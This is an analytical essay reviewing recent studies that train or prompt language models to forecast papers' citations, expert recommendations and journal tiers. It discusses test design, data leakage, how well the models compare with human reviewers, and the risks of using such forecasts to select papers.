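In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the preprint server arXiv, all published by the end of 2024. The two papers in each pair come from the same subfield and about the same date, so a model can't succeed just by picking the older paper or the one from the busier field. Their citation counts differ by at least eight, and by at least 30% of the higher count. Physics accounts for 83% of the pairs.

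The model sees both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. It does this eight times for each pair, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training then makes every answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.58, so the model learns most from rare right answers on hard pairs. The training doesn't specify what kind of reasoning the model should use.

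Language models often favour whichever option comes first. Tong and colleagues therefore test every pair in both orders and count the answer as correct only if the model picks the right paper both times. Random guessing scores 25% on this test, and always choosing the first paper scores 0%. The smallest untrained model scored 5%, so at least in small models, some of the improvement from training comes from learning to ignore the order.

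The table gives results for the larger of the two models that Tong and colleagues trained from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

| Test papers | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| September to December 2025 only | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% on the papers up to 2024 without special training, getting only 11 fewer pairs right than the trained Qwen3. It did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) and worse in physics, the subject of most of Qwen3's extra training. Tong and colleagues don't give GPT-5.4's score on the papers from 2025. That score would have helped to show whether its success depends on prior information about the older papers.

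These pairs are easier to rank than two papers drawn at random because, in the test on papers up to 2024, one paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Suppose the natural logarithm of citations follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with that logarithm. The forecast would pick the right paper in 67% of all pairs, 72% of pairs where one paper has at least twice as many citations, and 80% where it has at least five times as many. An accuracy of 83% on such pairs may therefore not require a correlation much above 0.5, although the rule about order makes the test somewhat stricter.

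Some of what the model learned carries over to other fields. After extra training on computer science alone, its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics. The gain in biology is less certain because the model got only nine more pairs right.

### A trained model against human reviewers

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, compare a trained model with human reviewers. They took an older and smaller Qwen model and first trained it to write conference reviews. They then rewarded it for ratings that matched later citations:

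reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target| + bonus

The target score is the paper's citation count divided by 5, up to a maximum of 10, so a paper with 50 or more citations should get a 10. The model gets a 4-point bonus for giving at least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations.

A proper test of the model uses 2,365 papers that a conference rejected and that later appeared elsewhere, none of which were in the training data. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with citations across all of these papers. Among the 1,000 most cited of them, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.49 for human reviewers. Among the 1,000 most cited accepted papers, it was 0.43 for the model and 0.18 for human reviewers, but the model had trained on those papers' citation counts, so this comparison does not test whether it can forecast citations.

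Most of these papers were rejected because reviewers gave them low scores, so the reviewers' scores cover a narrow range, which puts the reviewers at a disadvantage here. This range restriction affects the model's ratings much less, and it also had much less effect on authors' rankings at ICML 2023.

Some of the reported figures also conflict. Of the 1,000 papers, the hundred most cited had an average human reviewer rating of 5.32 and the hundred least cited had 5.06, with little trend in between. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9, as they did among papers rejected from ICLR 2025, these averages would imply a correlation of about 0.05 rather than the reported 0.49. The model's correlation is 0.61 for all 2,365 papers but 0.79 for a random fifth of them, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. The model probably ranks these papers better than their reviewers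 did, but the study does not reliably show how much better.

A model that ranks papers fairly well can still miss most of the highly cited ones. Rasool and colleagues count the 211 papers with at least 29 citations as highly cited. The model gave a rating of 7 or more to only 20 of them, though human reviewers did so for only about three.

### Why untrained models can do worse than reviewers

Fan Huang and Hongyu Zhou reach a less favourable conclusion in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the titles and abstracts of ICLR 2025 submissions and tried five ways of asking it to judge them. Scoring papers in groups of five predicted citations best, with a correlation of 0.38. Comparing papers in pairs gave 0.31, and scoring them one at a time gave 0.24. Human scores had a correlation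 of 0.57 on the same 126 papers.

| | Rasool and colleagues | Huang and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 rejected papers with the most citations | 126 ICLR submissions with widely spread scores |
| Training on citations | Yes | No |
| What the model had to judge | Long-term impact | Quality |
| Model's correlation with citations | 0.78 | 0.38 at best |
| Human reviewers' correlation | 0.49 | 0.57 |

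Training on citations explains part of the difference. When Rasool and colleagues gave their prompt to the original Qwen model, its correlation was 0.38. Training on reviews alone raised it to 0.68, and further training on citations raised it to between 0.72 and 0.78, depending on the method. The choice of model also matters. Without citation training, GPT-4o reached 0.55 and DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before answering, reached 0.75.

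The prompts also differed: Rasool and colleagues asked about a paper's influence over the next five to ten years, while Huang and Zhou asked how good the paper was. The human reviewers in both studies were mainly judging quality, so only Rasool and colleagues' model was asked to predict the outcome used to measure success.

Most of the remaining gap between GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers comes from the choice of papers. Huang and Zhou chose papers with an unusually wide spread of human scores, which raised the human correlation above the roughly 0.35 expected in an ordinary set of submissions. Correcting for this lowers the model's correlation much less, because its group scores agreed only weakly with the human ones (0.24). In an ordinary set, the model's correlation would be about 0.33 for papers scored in groups, close to the human figure, and 0.14 for papers scored singly.

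Group scoring also seems to help predict citations beyond what the human scores predict. With the human score held constant, its correlation with citations was 0.30 (95% range 0.13 to 0.46), while the correlations for the two other methods were no longer clearly different from zero. It also helped to rank papers within the accepted group, where the other four methods had correlations between −0.08 and 0.10. But it was the best of five methods on a small sample, so some of its success may be luck.

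Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, also find that language models' ratings track later citations more closely than they track human scores. When five models rated papers from their abstracts, none had a correlation above about 0.15 with human reviewers. Models that read full papers rated them far too highly, with averages of 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10. They most overrated the papers that humans scored lowest, so a fixed threshold on their scores would be of little use for rejecting weak submissions.

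### Predicting experts' recommendations and journal tiers

Other researchers have trained models to predict an expert judgement instead of a citation count. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, used data from H1 Connect, a service on which biomedical researchers recommend published articles. The models had to distinguish articles with at least three recommendations from articles in the same journal issues with none. GPT-4o-mini classified 84% correctly after training on examples. GPT-5, without such training, classified between 69% and 72% correctly. Always answering "recommended" would have been correct 53% of the time.

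Articles that the trained model picked also had more citations than those it didn't, after adjusting for field and year. If the reported statistic is defined in the usual way, a picked article had more than an unpicked one about 82% of the time. The experts' recommendations tracked citations even more closely, but the experts made them after publication, when some of the articles may already have been well known.

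Wu and colleagues took no unrecommended articles from *Nature*, *Science* and five other broad journals, which may have made the task easier. If the recommended group includes articles from those journals, a model could do well partly by recognising the style of their abstracts. The models had much more difficulty deciding whether experts had rated an article good, very good or exceptional. The best was right 46% of the time, against 33% by chance.

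Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that models should not learn from citations, because citations take years to accumulate, are unavailable when an editor decides, and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They instead trained models to predict the standing of an article's journal, on a four-level scale, from a short description of the article's question and theory that left out its methods and results. The accuracy of the best model in each of eight social sciences ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% by chance.

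In management, the best model was right 59% of the time. Individual journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36%, and their majority vote was right 42% of the time when there was no tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, two leading models from early 2026, averaged 34% and 31% across the eight fields.

Untrained models are better at ordering papers than these low scores suggest. A model that gives almost every article the second-highest level will have an accuracy near 25% even if it can identify the stronger of two articles. When Gong and colleagues showed models two management articles at a time, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the one from the higher-ranked journal 77% of the time, and their own trained model did so 84% of the time. Training therefore improved where the models set the boundaries between levels, as well as how they ordered articles.

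Gong and colleagues argue that their models don't merely recognise surface features of each journal, because untrained models would then have done well too. But a model learns which features go with which level from the training examples, which an untrained model hasn't seen. If the top journals in a field favour certain subjects or theories, a model can learn to recognise those without judging an article's merit.

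### What a model may already know

Leakage is most direct when a model has read about a paper's success during its original training. A current model given the abstract of the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks can predict that it will be highly cited without judging the paper. Leakage can also happen when the model does not recognise the paper. A model trained on text from 2025 has learned that large language models became a dominant subject, which helps it rate even an obscure 2019 paper about them.

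Extra training can also leak information about the future. Suppose researchers train a model on papers from 2024, using citation counts from the end of 2025, and test it on a paper from January 2025. The training counts partly reflect which topics were popular during 2025, and nobody knew that when the test paper appeared.

A clean test of a model's citation forecasts needs papers that first appeared after the model's original training ended. Any citation counts used in its further training must date from before those papers appeared. The model must read the first released version of each paper, without searching the web, and researchers must choose the test papers without regard to their later success.

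| Test | Could the model have read about the papers? | Did later information enter its extra training? | Time to collect citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, papers from September to December 2025 | No | Probably | 7 to 11 months |
| Rasool and colleagues, papers public after June 2024 | Not ruled out | Yes | Up to 18 months |
| Huang and Zhou | Unlikely | No extra training | 17 months |
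| Akella and colleagues | Yes | No extra training | 5 years |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | At least 4 years |

None of the models with extra training passes every part of this test. Tong and colleagues' models come closest, since the Qwen3 models came out in July and August 2025. But the researchers appear to have gathered the citation counts for their training papers around December 2025. They also chose pairs with large differences in citations, which a forecaster could not do in advance.

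Their results are weak evidence that knowledge from after a paper's publication helps the models. The Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, before any of the 2025 test papers. The largest trained version judged 81.5% of the pairs from before 2025 correctly, but only 73.9% of those from 2025. Qwen3, which had seen text from a later period, did equally well on both sets. The two sets also differ in their mix of fields and in the size of the citation gaps, so leakage of later knowledge is not the only possible explanation.

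Gong and colleagues tested their models only on articles published after June 2025. This cutoff protects less against leakage in economics and other fields where working papers circulate long before publication, because a model may already have seen the text and perhaps even the name of the journal that accepted it. One of their tests does address leakage from extra training. A model trained only on management articles from 2015 to 2020 was right 47% of the time on the new articles, compared with 58% for the same model trained on recent articles.

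Of the tests that use citations, Huang and Zhou's best avoids leakage, because OpenAI released the model, GPT-4o-mini, a few months before authors submitted their papers to ICLR 2025. Its forecasts were also among the weakest, but the absence of leakage may not be why, since the model was small and was asked to judge quality.

The cleaner tests in the table also give papers the least time to collect citations. In Tong and colleagues' test on papers from late 2025, a computer science or physics paper had to gain at least 32 more citations than its partner in less than a year. Few papers gain citations that fast, and the test measures immediate popularity rather than lasting influence. The newest models are the hardest to test, because the only papers they cannot have seen have hardly any citations yet. A clean ten-year forecast would require a model trained only on text from before, say, 2016.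 Rasool and colleagues leave such a test to future work.

### Topic, style and merit

Even a clean forecast may owe little to a paper's merit. Rasool and colleagues tried several simple statistical methods on their rejected papers.

| Information used | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Year and conference | 0.31 |
| Topic and year | 0.38 |
| Authors' past citations | 0.42 |
| Numerical summary of the title and abstract | 0.49 |
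| All of these | 0.53 |
| Human reviewers | 0.49 |
| Trained language model | 0.78 |

If these figures are right, someone who knew only a paper's topic, age, authors and abstract could forecast its citations about as well as the reviewers who read it. The language model did considerably better, but the main text added little to its forecasts. Its correlation was 0.74 with only the title and abstract. The instructions and the paper together had to fit into 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), so even when the model was given the main text, it received only the opening and could not check the paper's proofs or experiments.

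Topic does not fully explain these results, however. Training still improved the accuracy of Tong and colleagues' models by 8 to 12 percentage points, both when they compared papers on closely similar subjects and when they compared papers from the same professor. Rasool and colleagues' model still had a correlation of 0.62 when they ranked papers only against others from the same area and year.

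What remains could include how useful the contribution sounds. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model correctly favours a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer. This is sensible for a forecaster to consider, since choosing a question that many people need answered is part of doing influential research, but the same reasoning would apply if the algorithm did not work.

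Writing style may also affect the forecasts. Huang and Zhou cite a study in which automatically rewriting 60 ICLR papers, mostly by changing their style and without adding experiments, raised their scores from AI reviewers. Nobody has shown that such a rewrite would also raise citations. If it raised a paper's forecast but not its citations, the model would have learned to associate citations with a style that anyone can copy.

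### If forecasts guided selection

If a conference used forecasts to choose papers, authors would start copying such signs. They could run their abstracts through a similar model and revise them until the predicted citations rose. Rasool and colleagues did not test how easily authors could manipulate their model. They advise against using it to accept, reject or give lower priority to submissions, and suggest showing editors the model's rating beside the average human rating, so that a large difference can prompt another review.

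Even that use would produce many false positives. In a small test on 91 rejected papers, of which 20 became highly cited, the nine papers the model rated highest included three of the 20. Nine papers picked at random would include about two.

If many venues used the same model, good papers would also lose some of the protection that inconsistent reviewing gives them. Suppose a paper has a 40% chance of acceptance at each of three conferences. If the conferences decide independently, it has a 78% chance of being accepted by at least one. If they all follow the same forecast and it underrates the paper, all three will reject it. Lawrence's warning about reviewing systems that are consistently wrong applies especially to software that every venue can use.

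Forecasts could also become self-fulfilling, much as false popularity became real in the music experiments. A paper with a low forecast would get a less prominent place, so fewer people would read and cite it. The next model would train on those citations and learn to rate similar papers even lower. Its measured accuracy might rise while its ability to recognise useful work stayed the same or declined.

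Tong and colleagues used their citation forecaster to train a second model to suggest research ideas, rewarding it when the forecaster ranked one of its ideas above another. Three other language models rated its ideas more promising than the untrained version's in 81.5% of cases. But the judges were also asked to predict which idea would be cited more, and nobody carried out the research. The result shows that a model can learn to write proposals that other models predict will be cited more.

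A conference that adopted forecasts could still measure their accuracy by ignoring them for a random share of submissions. Comparing forecasts with later citations in that group would show how well the model predicts when its forecasts don't influence those citations.
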